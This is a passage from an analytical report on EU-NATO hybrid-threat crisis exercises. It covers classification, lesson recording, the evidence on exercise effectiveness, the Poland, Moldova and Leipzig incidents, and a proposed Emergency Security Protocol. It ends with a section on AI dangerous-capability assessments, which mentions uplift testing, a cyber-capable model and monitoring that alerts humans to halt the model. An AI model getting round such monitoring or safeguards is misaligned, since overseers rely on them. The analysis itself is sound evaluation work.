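Staff have found more ways to work around the limits. In the year to May 2026, the EU and NATO named points of contact for a cyber crisis and held their first joint conference for analysts of foreign information manipulation. NATO released its medical action plan to EU staff. Individual allies also invited EU staff to consultations on NATO defence planning, so the EU could learn about some national plans directly from those countries. The progress report for that year records no new general arrangement for exchanging classified information.

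Intelligence analysts have another workaround, which the EU and NATO call Parallel and Coordinated Assessments. Analysts from both organisations study the same threat and coordinate their work, apparently without having to merge their evidence. They issued one assessment on threats to critical infrastructure in July 2024 and planned another on cyber threats for June 2025. The method would suit a hybrid crisis well if it could be done quickly, since officials may need to know that both organisations suspect the same attacker more than they need to see each other's sources.

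Meduza's *NATO to start sharing classified military info with E.U. and defense industry* (January 2025) cited a Bloomberg report that NATO would share some classified standards with the EU. But the progress report published that spring mentions only the release of unclassified standards. NATO may have shared the classified ones separately, but the public record does not confirm it.

The practical needs have changed little. The European Leadership Network's *EU-NATO relations* (2017) recommended expanding secure communications, giving more EU staff security clearances and training them to handle classified information. The European Parliament's *Implementation of the common security and defence policy* (January 2026) still called for better vetting, secure systems and more intelligence-sharing with NATO.

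### Choosing a classification

Planners who keep an exercise at the restricted level can include far more specialists. A communications officer, an energy economist and an agency's malware analyst can take part without waiting for clearance and can work closer to their usual desks. More governments may also be able to join. The planners of PACE17 expected most messages to be restricted or lower, which suggests much of the coordination did not depend on highly classified details.

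A higher classification lets planners use real weaknesses, intelligence methods and response plans in an exercise. Military and intelligence staff may need these details to judge whether an attack is plausible or a response would work. Without them, players may agree on an action that would be impossible in practice. However, a higher classification also shrinks the group, slows messages and makes it less likely that someone with unusual knowledge will notice a connection.

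In PACE17, NATO's news reports were classified along with the rest of its scenario, so players needed a secure setting even for material that did not look sensitive. A better design would separate the scenario into layers. Everyone could read the news reports, the effects of the attacks and the clues that connect them, while a smaller group had access to the technical weakness and the intelligence source.

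In the tanker case, everyone would know that somebody had stolen the schedule and that the false posts named the right ships. Only cleared players would know which flaw the hackers had used and how an allied intelligence service had discovered it. The planners would need time to check that the open layer did not reveal the secret one. They would also have to make sure that the open layer included the clue linking the events, because specialists without clearance could not make the connection if that clue were only in another department's classified files.

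## How results are recorded, and what the evidence shows

The official account of PACE17 began with what the players remembered, although the directing staff had two logbooks of messages and the EEAS communications centre had two weeks of traffic counts. The exercise ended on 11 October 2017, and the Council of the EU's instructions required everyone in the training audience to send the lead official at the EEAS a "first impression report" by 21 October, either individually or as an office. Member governments could choose to send one too.

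The form had 11 headings. Players commented on whether the exercise achieved its aim and objectives, the planning and the scenario, how well the EEAS and the Commission coordinated, and how information flowed. They also had to explain any real emergency that interrupted play.

The answers to these sensible questions are opinions. If an official writes that NATO was slow to reply, an evaluator learns that the delay mattered but needs the message logs to find where it happened. The instructions called for basing the final report on these impressions and keeping the logged messages "for later analysis or reuse".

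### Who agreed the final report

| Step | Who carried it out | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| First impression reports | Players; governments if they wished | 21 October 2017 |
| Collection of lessons | Each institution for its own players; directing staff for planning and conduct | None |
| Draft final report | Planners and the responsible officials | To be decided |
| Post-exercise discussion | Planners and national exercise experts, meeting as the Politico-Military Group | To be decided |
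| Exchange of lessons with NATO | EU and NATO | To be decided |
| Final report goes to the Political and Security Committee | The committee's ambassadors, who take note of it | Five weeks after the discussion |

Only the first step had a date. The five-week limit at the end ran from a meeting that nobody had yet scheduled.

The people who judged the exercise had also planned it or played in it. The Politico-Military Group, a committee of national delegates, agreed the exercise instructions in July and later had to agree the report. The ambassadors who took note of that report had been players in phase I. Participants often know best what went wrong, but they also have reasons to understate it, and no outside observers could correct them.

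Because the institutions collected lessons separately, delays between them could also be missed. Suppose a warning left the EEAS in the morning and reached the right Commission department in the evening. EEAS players might report that they had sent it promptly, and Commission players that they had acted as soon as it arrived. Both reports would be true, but neither would show the delay. Someone had to compare the institutions' lessons to find it, and PACE17 was supposed to test these handoffs.

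NATO drew its own lessons, and the two organisations agreed to share their recommendations "to the extent possible". At the end of May 2018, the European External Action Service's *Third progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2018) still described the exchange as a future step, to follow once both sides had completed their post-exercise reports. That description appears among plans for the November 2018 exercise, so it may refer to that exercise.

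### From a lesson to a change

Staff who work on military exercises distinguish between a lesson "observed", "identified" and "learned". A lesson is observed when someone records a problem, such as an agency being unable to open an encrypted file. It is identified when someone has found the cause, perhaps that nobody was responsible for renewing the keys, and proposed a remedy. It is learned only when the remedy is in place and someone has checked that it works, for instance by sending the agency another encrypted file six months later without warning.

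A final report can stop at the first stage and still look thorough. The history of the EU Playbook shows how long the later stages can take. In June 2018, the European Commission promised in *Implementation of the Joint Framework on countering hybrid threats* (2018) that the EU and NATO would revise their playbooks in light of PACE17, but elsewhere in the document it promised only to consider updating the EU's version after the next exercise. In May 2019, the Commission's *Report on the implementation of the 2016 Joint Framework* (2019) described a revision as only "under consideration". The new Playbook appeared in April 2023, five and a half years after PACE17.

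The revision is the clearest documented change that the PACE exercises contributed to, although the European Commission did not link it to a particular exercise. It came five months after the hybrid phase of Integrated Resolve 2022, so some of the lessons behind it may come from that exercise rather than from 2017. There is no public comparison of how players performed under the old version and the new one.

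Intelligence sharing changed faster. By May 2018, the EU's Hybrid Fusion Cell and its NATO counterpart, the Hybrid Analysis Branch, could communicate through an EU version of BICES, NATO's network for classified intelligence. They already had a secure video link. The timing suggests a response to PACE17, but the European External Action Service did not link the two. The PACE17 instructions had listed the EU intelligence centre that houses the cell as a BICES user, so technicians may have been extending the network anyway.

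### Procedures and processes, not individuals

The rule was that evaluators would judge "procedures and processes, not individuals". An official who forwarded a warning to the wrong office is more likely to admit it if the admission can't end up in a personnel file. The admission may also be more useful than blame, since the next person could make the same mistake if, for example, two mailboxes have nearly identical names. The rule probably also makes it easier for governments to send players.

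However, the rule sets no standard for how well a procedure has to work. PACE17's objectives were to "test" the crisis arrangements, "exchange" classified information and "trigger" discussions in Council committees. None came with a time limit or a required level of accuracy. If a classified file took nine hours to reach NATO in one exercise and nine minutes in the next, both exercises would meet the objective of exchanging classified information. A report that recorded only whether the objective was met would not show the improvement.

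Evaluators could measure procedures without naming anyone. They could use the logs to calculate how long each inject took to reach the office that needed it, how many went to the wrong place first, and how often one office reported a link that another had missed. They could also count the hints the directing staff had to give. If the EU institutions made such calculations in 2017, they have not published them.

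The rule can also hide a procedure's dependence on a few capable people. For example, a warning might move quickly because one duty officer remembered a colleague's mobile number, and the procedure would appear to work until that officer changed jobs. An evaluator could record that the message travelled outside the official route without identifying the officer.

The evaluators were not always independent in later editions. According to the European Commission's *Programme of major crisis management exercises* (2024), the strategic communications task force in the Commission's communication department contributed to the planning team, directing staff, players and evaluators for Integrated Resolve 2024. The players were not supposed to know the scenario in advance, so different people presumably filled these roles. Even so, the evaluators may have had to criticise an exercise that their colleagues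 had designed.

### What the organisers found in 2017

The final reports on the exercises are not public. What remains are official progress reports, which mix praise with a few admissions.

The European Commission called the Playbook "invaluable as a tool to ease the interconnection between services" in PACE17, and described the scale of contact between EU and NATO staff as unprecedented. The scale of contact probably was unprecedented, because this was their first exercise of the kind. The Playbook's value is harder to judge without knowing how the services would have coped using their ordinary contacts.

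The only fault the Commission named was in exchanging classified information. The two staffs needed faster secure communications that still let a document's originator control who saw it. The finding is credible because it is specific, embarrassing to the people who reported it, and consistent with the air gap and registries described in the exercise instructions. But there is no data on how late messages arrived or whether a delay changed a decision. In May 2018, staff were still working on secure communications and clarifying how to exchange classified files.

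The same report helps clarify what happened in 2017. The German government had told parliament that the Hybrid Fusion Cell would not take part, although the instructions relied on the cell to trigger the EU's response. According to the Commission, PACE17 confirmed that the cell had reached full operational capacity, which strongly suggests that it did take part. The Commission also conceded that the cell had limited expertise in cyber matters, counter-intelligence, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, even though one of the exercise's two main storylines was a cyberattack. "Full operational capacity" evidently meant that the cell was up and running, even if it lacked some of the skills it needed.

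Contact with NATO also went further in 2017 than the instructions had planned. NATO took part for the first time in an IPCR roundtable chaired by the Council presidency, and senior EU officials joined discussions in the North Atlantic Council. The visits to each other's meetings in 2024 and 2025 therefore continued an existing practice. It is unclear how the roundtable fitted into the timetable, which ruled out contact with NATO's players in phase I and had the directing staff play the member states in phase II.

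### What they found from 2018 onwards

For the November 2018 exercises, the record is better on activity than on results. NATO's *Fourth progress report on the implementation of the common set of proposals* (2019) gives these details:

- NATO had liaison officers and a directing cell on EU premises, and the EU had a liaison officer at NATO.
- The staffs held three video conferences, only one of them classified.
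- NATO representatives attended both meetings of the Commission's ARGUS crisis committee, as well as meetings of the Political and Security Committee and the IPCR.
- NATO's staff had to respond to the EU's hybrid scenario and to a second NATO scenario at the same time.

Exchanging liaison officers was a practical way around slow classified links, because an officer in the building can ask questions in person. There is no record of whether the planners chose it for that reason. The list also omits what a government would most want to know, such as whether the video conferences corrected a mistaken assessment, or whether NATO staff neglected one scenario because they were busy with the other.

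NATO declared the pilot phase of PACE "successfully completed" in June 2019, while staff were still evaluating how the EU and NATO had worked together in the second exercise. A few weeks earlier, the European Commission had reported the "successful completion" of the 2018 exercise, although officials were still drafting the final report six months after play had ended. Member states still had to approve a separate report on lessons from working with NATO before NATO could see it. In both cases, "successful" can only have meant that the exercises had taken place as planned.

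The Commission had intended to use the November 2018 exercise to test a set of indicators for spotting weaknesses in critical infrastructure, but there seems to be no record of a result. It adopted the manual of indicators that same month. Its 2019 report mentions no result from the exercise and describes further practical exercises as a proposed next step.

Less is public about CMX. In 2019, a cell of EU staff supplied NATO's players with "generic" EU crisis responses, six EU officials worked at NATO headquarters, and others briefed the North Atlantic Council. This gave the players a better idea of what the EU might do than if the directing staff had guessed, but generic responses could not show how EU governments would react to that crisis. NATO's public accounts of the 2019, 2023 and 2025 editions do not appear to mention any fault that the players found or any change that followed.

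For Integrated Resolve 2024, the only public sign of a fault is the unspecified "bottlenecks" that The Baltic Times reported from Estonia, a term too vague for anyone to check whether the problems were fixed. The number of participants is also uncertain. News reports counted 24 member states, but the European Commission's exercise programme, circulated a month after the exercise, names only 14, and it may reflect an earlier stage of planning.

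| Exercise | Fault named in public | Change on record |
|---|---|---|
| PACE17 | Slow and difficult exchange of classified information | New intelligence link in 2018, not explicitly tied to the exercise; Playbook revised in 2023 |
| EU HEX-ML 18 | None | Review of the PACE concept; Playbook revised in 2023 |
| CMX 2019, 2023 and 2025 | None | None |
| Integrated Resolve 2024 | Unspecified bottlenecks | None |

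Wider reporting on hybrid threats has the same weakness. In May 2024, Spain led an exercise on protecting underwater infrastructure, and the European Commission reported a successful test of a network for sharing maritime information. But the test concerned the exercise's illegal fishing scenario, so it is little evidence of how the network would perform if someone cut a cable. Energy companies also underwent stress tests for sabotage and other hybrid threats in 2023, which led to an assessment with recommendations, but the assessment is classified.

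According to Agence Europe's *EU and NATO continue to make progress in their partnership* (2026), the EEAS described progress in the whole EU-NATO partnership in the year to May 2026 as "substantial", though the EEAS was describing its own work.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a list of broken procedures would help an attacker decide where to strike. But without revealing a weakness, the EU and NATO could publish how many recommendations each exercise produced, how many they had carried out after a year, and how many they had tested again.

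### What research on exercises has found

Researchers have studied hospital and public health exercises much more than political ones. This research is still relevant, because a hospital in a disaster also depends on warnings, handoffs and cooperation between people who rarely work together.

*Effectiveness of hospital staff mass-casualty incident training methods* (Hsu and colleagues, 2004) systematically reviewed 21 studies evaluating disaster training for hospital staff, selected from 243 potentially relevant publications. Seventeen concerned drills, four concerned training with computers or other technology, and none concerned table-top exercises. The studies used different measures, and most had serious design weaknesses. The review concluded that drills could familiarise staff with disaster procedures and expose problems in areas such as command, communications and patient movement.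 It found too little evidence on the other methods to support a recommendation.

*Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (Dausey, Buehler and Lurie, 2007) covers something closer to a political exercise. It reports on 31 tabletop exercises the researchers ran with American state and local health departments between 2003 and 2006, drawing on participants' self-assessments, evaluation forms and reports written afterwards. Nearly all the departments struggled with the same kinds of problem, including disease surveillance, communications, and command and control, while their strengths varied. This is good evidence that exercises can find faults, since one badly written scenario could hardly have produced the same difficulties in so many places. But the study did not establish that the departments later improved. The researchers called for reliable performance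 measures and for repeat exercises to test whether fixes had worked.

In a third study, *Use of After Action Reports (AARs) to Promote Organizational and Systems Learning in Emergency Preparedness*, Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2012) reviewed reports on real emergencies from an American government database. They found that different agencies reported the same challenges in different types of incident, and that weaknesses in how agencies wrote the reports limited what others could learn from them.

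None of the three studies shows that people who took part in an exercise handled a later emergency better than similar people who did not. For CMX and PACE, there seems to be no published comparison of that kind. The hospital findings may also make political exercises look more effective than they are, because hospital staff can repeat a physical task in a drill until they improve, whereas an ambassador may take part in only one CMX during a posting.

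### Objections to exercises as evidence

Players know that the crisis is fictional. In PACE17 they also knew the dates, attended an information session on 4 September and were expected to have read the Playbook beforehand. Technicians had already checked the communications. A good performance under those conditions shows what officials can do when prepared, which is likely to be better than what they would do in an unexpected crisis. Failures are more informative, because officials who cannot get a file to NATO on time after weeks of preparation are unlikely to do better when surprised.

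Governments have to agree to take part, so planners have good reason to avoid scenarios that would embarrass one of them. A scenario in which a member government secretly helped the attacker, or blocked every decision for unrelated reasons, would be realistic enough to be worth practising but might never be approved. Fictional countries such as FROTERRE make it easier to discuss a hostile state, but they do not remove disagreements among allies. A decision may go smoothly in the exercise only because the planners left out the issue that would have divided the players.

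Busy leaders may also send deputies. The PACE17 instructions listed the EU's foreign policy chief and the commissioners among the participants, but the directing staff stood in for part of the senior level in phase II. A deputy can practise preparing a recommendation, but can less easily reproduce a minister's fear of a hostile newspaper or a lost vote, which can delay a decision more than a missing document. Some governments do involve their leaders, as Latvia did in 2019, and exercises with real ministers deserve more weight as evidence about political decisions.

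The objection that the same lessons keep recurring is more damaging, because the official record supports it. Staff identified secure communications as a problem in 2017, and the European Parliament was still asking for better secure systems in January 2026. The Fusion Cell lacked cyber and counter-intelligence specialists in 2018 and was still trying to recruit them in 2019. Exercises didn't cause a recruitment freeze or a political dispute over Cyprus. But when exercises keep finding the same fault, finding it again adds little, and the money might be better spent fixing it.

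Finally, there is no comparison group, so it is hard to separate the effect of the exercises from that of other changes. Staff contacts between the EU and NATO have multiplied since 2016, but so have joint meetings, liaison arrangements and shared threats. In March 2018, for example, Romania ran short of human immunoglobulin, a blood product used as a medicine, and asked both organisations for help. Their disaster response centres held a video conference with Austria and the United States, the first time the two centres had worked together in this way during an emergency. The European External Action Service attributed this cooperation to closer contact between staff. PACE17, which had ended five months earlier, may have helped, but the EU's centre had also joined a planning conference in February 2018 for a disaster exercise run by NATO's centre.

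Supporters of exercises can argue that rehearsal is useful even when it measures nothing, because officials meet the people they will need to call and discover which forms, passwords and telephone numbers no longer work. This argument is convincing for simple faults, such as an agency being unable to open an encrypted file, which can be identified without a comparison group. It is much weaker as support for a claim that the EU or NATO is ready for a hybrid attack, because one successful exercise with a known date and a favorable scenario could have many explanations.

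A small test would produce better evidence. The organisers could choose by lot which of the willing governments take part in an exercise first. A few months later, before the others have their turn, they could send an unannounced test warning to the national contact points in both groups and compare how quickly they reply. Drawing lots would make the comparison fairer, because governments that choose to join may be better organised to begin with.

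## What real hybrid attacks have shown about the rehearsed procedures

A real attack tests officials without warning, which an exercise scheduled months ahead cannot do. Three recent cases are relevant to the procedures that CMX and PACE rehearse: the drones that entered Poland in September 2025, the interference in Moldova's election later that month, and the attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport in August 2026. There seems to be no public evidence that an exercise improved or harmed the response to any of them, but they can still show where the difficulties arose.

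### Poland: a fast response and a dispute over intent

On the night of 9 to 10 September 2025, during a Russian air attack on Ukraine, about 20 drones crossed into Poland. Polish and Dutch fighter jets shot some of them down, and several airports closed, including Warsaw's. Part of the warning came from Belarus, a close ally of Russia. Poland's most senior general, Wiesław Kukuła, confirmed that Belarus had told the Poles that drones were heading their way.

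Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 the same day. The allies' ambassadors held them at their weekly meeting, which was already scheduled. Two days later NATO announced Eastern Sentry, an operation that sent more aircraft and air defences to its eastern members.

This response was much faster than could be expected in the invented port case. Radar operators could see the drones, crews were already on standby, and nobody had to persuade another ministry that the event was serious. The speed is therefore weak evidence of how the same governments would handle a computer failure and a rumour.

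The argument was about whether Russia had sent the drones into Poland deliberately. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, blamed Russia at once, while Russia's defence ministry said that it had not planned to hit targets in Poland. On 11 September President Trump said that the incursion could have been a mistake, and Tusk publicly rejected that the next day. Both leaders accepted that the drones were Russian. Allies would have found it much harder to agree on a punishment, but Eastern Sentry could go ahead because extra air defence makes sense whether Russia aimed the drones at Poland or lost control of them.

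Within hours, false claims spread online that Ukraine had sent the drones to draw Poland into the war. About a week later, Polish media reported that a missile from a Polish F-16, not a drone, had probably damaged a house in the village of Wyryki. The president's security office complained that nobody had told the president. The government answered that Russia was responsible for all the damage because it had sent the drones.

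That answer may be fair, but it came late. People who had accepted pictures of the house as proof of a Russian strike now had a reason to doubt the rest of the official account. An exercise could rehearse how investigators pass an awkward fact to press officers, who need to publish it before somebody else does.

### Moldova: an attack with a date in the calendar

Moldova, which belongs to neither the EU nor NATO, held a parliamentary election on 28 September 2025. For months, its government had accused Russia of buying votes and paying people to spread false stories, which Russia denied. Six days before the vote, police detained 74 people over an alleged Russian-backed plan to cause riots. On election day, officials reported cyberattacks on electoral systems and hoax bomb threats at polling stations abroad.

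The EU had deployed Hybrid Rapid Response Teams in advance, according to *Can Europe's new Emergency Security Protocol deliver a credible response* (2026), a commentary from EUISS, the EU's own security research institute. These teams are groups of specialists that the EU can lend to a government facing a hybrid campaign. As with the 2024 European elections, officials knew the date of the likely attack and could prepare for it.

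The governing party kept its majority, but this is weak evidence that the teams made a difference. Moldovans had many reasons to vote as they did, and there seems to be no public account of what the teams found or changed.

The government attributed the incidents immediately because it already suspected Russia when the campaign began. That helped it warn voters early, but officials who expect Russian interference may also blame Russia for a prankster's hoax call without checking. The governing party was also standing for election, so its opponents could dismiss even a well-founded warning as campaigning. An outside team might be more believable, provided it is willing to say when an incident has an innocent explanation.

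### Leipzig: four weeks to name Russia

On the evening of 4 August 2026, a drone carrying explosives was found near a Ukrainian plane loaded with ammunition at Leipzig/Halle Airport in eastern Germany. The Irish Times' *Leipzig drone bomb was found near Ukrainian plane carrying ammunition* (2026) reported that a minister said a "ripped" detonator had stopped the device from going off, and that two days after the discovery investigators were still asking whether a foreign state was involved. The incident also disrupted flights, according to RFE/RL's *Germany Says Russia Behind 'Hybrid Attack' At Leipzig Airport*.

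On 1 September, 28 days after the discovery, Germany blamed Russia for the attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport. The interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, said the attempt fitted a known pattern of Russian hybrid operations. The foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, announced that Germany would close the Russian consulate in Bonn from 18 September and cancel the operating contract of the Russian House, a cultural centre in Berlin. *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both announcements. Germany also planned stricter entry controls for Russians and wanted further EU sanctions, according to *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack, closes consulate and cultural center* (Thomas, 2026).

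Accounts of the incident were still changing in September. The first reports described one drone near the plane, but Thomas wrote of three drones linked to the incident, one of which had reportedly struck a Ukrainian Antonov without exploding. If German officials briefed other governments in the first days, they may have had to correct themselves later.

According to i24NEWS's *Russia behind failed Leipzig airport drone attack, Germany says following investigation* (2026), the federal investigation had found a "professional" level of technical skill that could only point to Russia. Skill alone is weak evidence, because it narrows the list of suspects without showing who gave the order. The planners of PACE17 included the same problem in their scenario by giving a hacking group a sudden and unexplained improvement in ability. The target strengthens the German case, since Russia had an obvious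 interest in destroying ammunition on a Ukrainian aircraft. Eleven days after the announcement, Euronews' *Drone attack on Leipzig* (2026) reported clues that apparently led to a Russian intelligence service. Investigators may have had better evidence all along and kept it secret.

Arguing from a pattern of incidents requires similar care. In October 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, told the European Parliament that two incidents might be coincidence but that "three, five, 10" were a deliberate campaign, The Sun (Malaysia) reported. Her examples included Russian air incursions into Poland, Estonia and Romania, but also drones over Denmark, Germany and Belgium that nobody had identified. A long list of incidents is persuasive only if somebody has checked each one. Otherwise the reasoning is circular, because unexplained drones are counted as evidence against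 Russia, and that evidence is then used to blame Russia for the next drone.

Much of the warning's route is unclear, including who first noticed the drone and whether Germany raised it in the EU's crisis channels or at NATO during August. Germany could have done so quietly, at an ordinary meeting or through an IPCR monitoring page. The publicly known response consisted mainly of a German investigation, a German attribution, and penalties that Germany could impose alone. Only the sanctions required the agreement of the other 26 EU governments.

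In November 2026, the Danish security service blamed Russian intelligence for an assassination plot it had stopped, and Estonian authorities blamed Russia's military intelligence for an attempted arson attack on a drone manufacturer. EUISS cites both cases as signs of how varied the threat has become. They also show how evidence is spread across countries, because each country investigates its own incidents and a shared campaign becomes visible only when somebody compares the files.

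| | Poland, September 2025 | Moldova, September 2025 | Leipzig, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time until the government blamed Russia | Hours | Accusation came before the vote | 28 days |
| What remained in dispute | Whether Russia meant to do it | Russia denied interfering | How far the public evidence proved a Russian order |
| Joint procedure on record | Article 4 consultations | EU Hybrid Rapid Response Teams | None confirmed; Germany sought EU sanctions |
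| Main response | NATO air defence | National policing with EU help | National diplomatic penalties |

The 28 days also matter for exercise design. PACE17 lasted two weeks, and its member states took part only in the first. At Leipzig's pace, the exercise would have ended two weeks before the German government was ready to name a culprit. In an exercise of that length, the directing staff can either give the players an attribution far earlier than they would get one in reality, or leave the question open and see what governments are willing to do without an answer. The second option is less satisfying to play and probably more useful. Integrated Resolve 2026 lasted almost five weeks, which left room for a slower investigation.

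### The Emergency Security Protocol

Two weeks after Germany's announcement, the Commission proposed a new way of bringing governments together. Von der Leyen had already argued for something similar in Lithuania, where she said that countries facing hybrid attacks "should be able to count on European solidarity", according to the EEAS's *Statement by President von der Leyen in Lithuania*. She named the idea the Emergency Security Protocol in her annual State of the Union speech on 16 September 2026.

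The European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026) says it would be Europe's own "NATO Article 4". If one member state triggered it, all of them would meet to shape a coordinated response.

The protocol is meant for attacks that threaten a country's security but fall short of armed aggression, such as cyberattacks, sabotage and arson. The EU treaties already have a mutual defence clause for armed aggression and a solidarity clause for terrorist attacks and disasters. Neither clearly covers a drone that fails to explode or a factory fire that might be insurance fraud. According to BlackSeaNews' *Міністри оборони ЄС обговорять «надзвичайний протокол» для реагування на гібридні атаки*, Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, said the protocol would set out how the Commission, the member states and the EEAS could act together below the threshold of armed aggression and which tools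 they could use at each level.

On paper, the protocol would mainly change who decides. The Council presidency normally chooses whether to activate the IPCR fully, but under the protocol one government's request would apparently be enough to bring all 27 together. This matters most when the presidency is busy, unconvinced or reluctant to annoy the suspected attacker. Germany may have preferred to finish its own investigation first in August, in which case the change would have made little difference.

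#### For and against

Supporters want governments to start talking sooner. They can point out that four EU countries, Austria, Cyprus, Ireland and Malta, are outside NATO and so cannot invoke Article 4. The EU also controls measures that NATO lacks, including sanctions. According to BlackSeaNews's summary of a Politico report, a senior EU official mentioned options ranging from rapid response teams to financial support.

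Some capitals question what the protocol would add because they think NATO's existing arrangements already meet much of the need, according to the same Politico report. They have a point, since most EU governments would have to staff both sets of meetings. Separate meetings about the same drone could also produce differently worded statements, which an attacker could exploit. The exercises have not yet rehearsed this with the same real governments in both the NATO and EU meetings.

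The secrecy rules would also be an obstacle. With Cyprus present, ministers might have to discuss a less detailed version of any NATO assessment, or rely on whatever the affected country chose to show them.

EUISS takes a position between the two camps. In a commentary published on 30 November 2026, it argues that the EU has enough instruments but needs to combine them better. The EU's 2022 framework for hybrid campaigns already provides for coordination, a shared assessment and rapid decisions. EUISS argues that the protocol would be valuable only if it linked urgent consultations to advance planning, a shared assessment of the wider campaign, and a graduated range of responses. Its doubts carry some weight because, as an EU agency, it has no obvious reason to belittle a Commission proposal.

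Leipzig shows why those conditions matter. Suppose that Germany had triggered the protocol on 5 August. The other governments would have met and heard that there was a drone, a bomb, a faulty detonator and no confirmed culprit. Without a plan, they could have expressed concern and gone home, whereas a plan would have let them begin with steps that need no culprit, such as warning every airport that handles Ukrainian cargo planes and asking whether anybody had seen the same type of drone. If a shared assessment later pointed to Russia, they could have moved on to a joint statement, and then to sanctions. Most of the early steps would have been useful even if the culprit had turned out to be a criminal gang.

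#### Where the proposal stands

EU defence ministers first discussed the protocol on 28 September 2026. Hybrid threats were on the agenda under "current affairs", alongside the Middle East and defence procurement, according to the Council of the EU's *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026). Euronews' *EU seeks hybrid threat playbook without duplicating NATO* (2026) reported that ministers backed further work on condition that the protocol complemented NATO and did not duplicate it.

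Support for further work does not amount to support for the protocol itself. *Αρχική η συζήτηση για πρωτόκολλο έκτακτης ανάγκης απέναντι στις υβριδικές επιθέσεις* (Κωστάκη, 2026) reports that Kallas told journalists afterwards that it was too early to judge whether a majority favoured the proposal. She also thought it too soon to say how the protocol would work, and wanted to develop it with the member states and NATO Secretary General Mark Rutte, according to Anadolu Agency's *AB Yüksek Temsilcisi Kallas, acil güvenlik protokolünün NATO'yla uyumlu olması gerektiğini söyledi*.

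EU representatives later attended NATO's annual Hybrid Symposium in Bucharest on 15 and 16 October, where participants discussed how to coordinate the alliance's response to Russia, according to NATO (2026). It is not clear whether they discussed the protocol. EU defence ministers met again on 17 November. The Council of the EU's published summary, also titled *Foreign Affairs Council (Defence)* (2026), listed China, Ukraine and transatlantic security and did not name the protocol, though ministers may have raised it under one of those headings.

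At the start of December, EUISS was still calling the protocol "proposed". In its commentary, it asked who would prepare the options, who would choose between them, and how the EU could act faster than it does now. The Commission's two sentences do not answer any of these questions.

Integrated Resolve 2026 probably did not test the idea either. Its instructions went to ambassadors in May, almost four months before von der Leyen's speech, and play began only three weeks after the ministers' first discussion. A short table-top exercise would be an easy way to test the protocol before governments commit to it. Planners could give national officials the facts Germany had on 5 August, ask them what they would do that day, and then run the same case through the IPCR. If the two meetings produced the same decisions at the same speed, the sceptics would have a strong argument.

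### What practice can change

Rehearsal can reduce some of the problems in these cases, even when governments disagree about Russia. A duty officer can learn whom to call about a drone beside a foreign aircraft and which details to have ready. Military investigators and press officers can practise correcting a public mistake, such as the one about the house in Wyryki, on the day they discover it. Analysts in several countries can agree in advance how to describe a drone or a detonator, so that they can easily spot a match between two cases.

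Practice can do less to shorten an investigation. Examining an unexploded bomb, tracing its parts and checking intelligence may take weeks however well the officials know each other. With better contacts, Germany might have received a useful clue from abroad sooner, but it could also have come under pressure to announce a conclusion before the evidence was ready.

Rehearsal helps least when governments have the same facts but want different things, because practice cannot remove a veto. Trump and Tusk's disagreement about Poland, for example, was not caused by a failure of communication. A government may doubt the evidence, fear escalation, depend on trade with the suspected attacker or distrust the government making the accusation.

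Exercises can still prepare officials for that disagreement if planners write it into the script. One fictional ally could call the attack an accident and maintain that position throughout the exercise. Staff would then have to separate the proposals that depend on assigning blame from those that do not, as NATO could do with Eastern Sentry.

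## How AI assessments handle influence and cyberattack now

CMX and PACE test how officials respond to an attack, whereas a dangerous-capability assessment measures how much an AI system could help someone carry one out. Developers usually run these assessments before releasing a model and publish the results in a system card, a long report on the model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. Most tests cover a single kind of harm.

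### Threat model, task, comparison and threshold

An assessment starts from a threat model, which describes who might do harm, how they would do it and what holds them back now. For example, a criminal gang might want to break into a hospital's network but have nobody who can find the weak point. Testers then choose a task that stands in for the difficult step, such as getting into a practice network with similar flaws. They compare the result with what would happen without the AI system. If the result reaches a set threshold, the developer has to act, for instance by adding safeguards or delaying release.

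Uplift is how much better people perform a task with an AI system than without it. Suppose 40 computing students try to get into the practice network in one day. The testers randomly give 20 of them the AI system and the other 20 only ordinary search tools. If ten succeed with the system and four without it, the success rate rises from 20% to 50%, an uplift of 30 percentage points. With professional hackers instead of students, 18 out of 20 might have succeeded without the system, leaving little room for uplift. The result depends on whether the testers recruited people like those in the threat model.

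Comparison groups are expensive, so developers often rely on estimates instead. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on an Anthropic system card, quotes the results of a biology exercise with the company's Mythos 5.2 model. Of 16 participants, 13 in one scenario and 14 in another said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. But the participants had not tried the task unaided, so these figures are guesses about how much the model helped. The graders also gave no report more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model may have saved people a lot of time on plans that would probably have failed.

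Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next biology threshold, but complained that it was unclear what result would have crossed it. PACE17's objectives had a similar weakness because they set no required speed or accuracy.

### Separate tests for separate harms

OpenAI gives cyberattack far more formal attention than influence. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists three groups of tracked capabilities: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in April 2025 and said it would deal with the risk through its usage rules and by investigating accounts that run influence operations.

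GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first OpenAI model to reach the Critical level in the cyber category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. At that level, the company's rules require safeguards even for use by its own staff. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of the model and set up monitoring that can alert a person to stop the model's work. Both models in the GPT-6.2 release of November 2026 have the same rating, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

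Anthropic tests for both harms. Its Mythos 5.2 card has a full section on cyber capabilities and covers malicious influence campaigns under "agentic safety", which concerns models that carry out long tasks using software tools. The cyber results also affect who can use the model. According to *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic sells one underlying model under two names. Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial cybersecurity or biomedical work can apply for Mythos.

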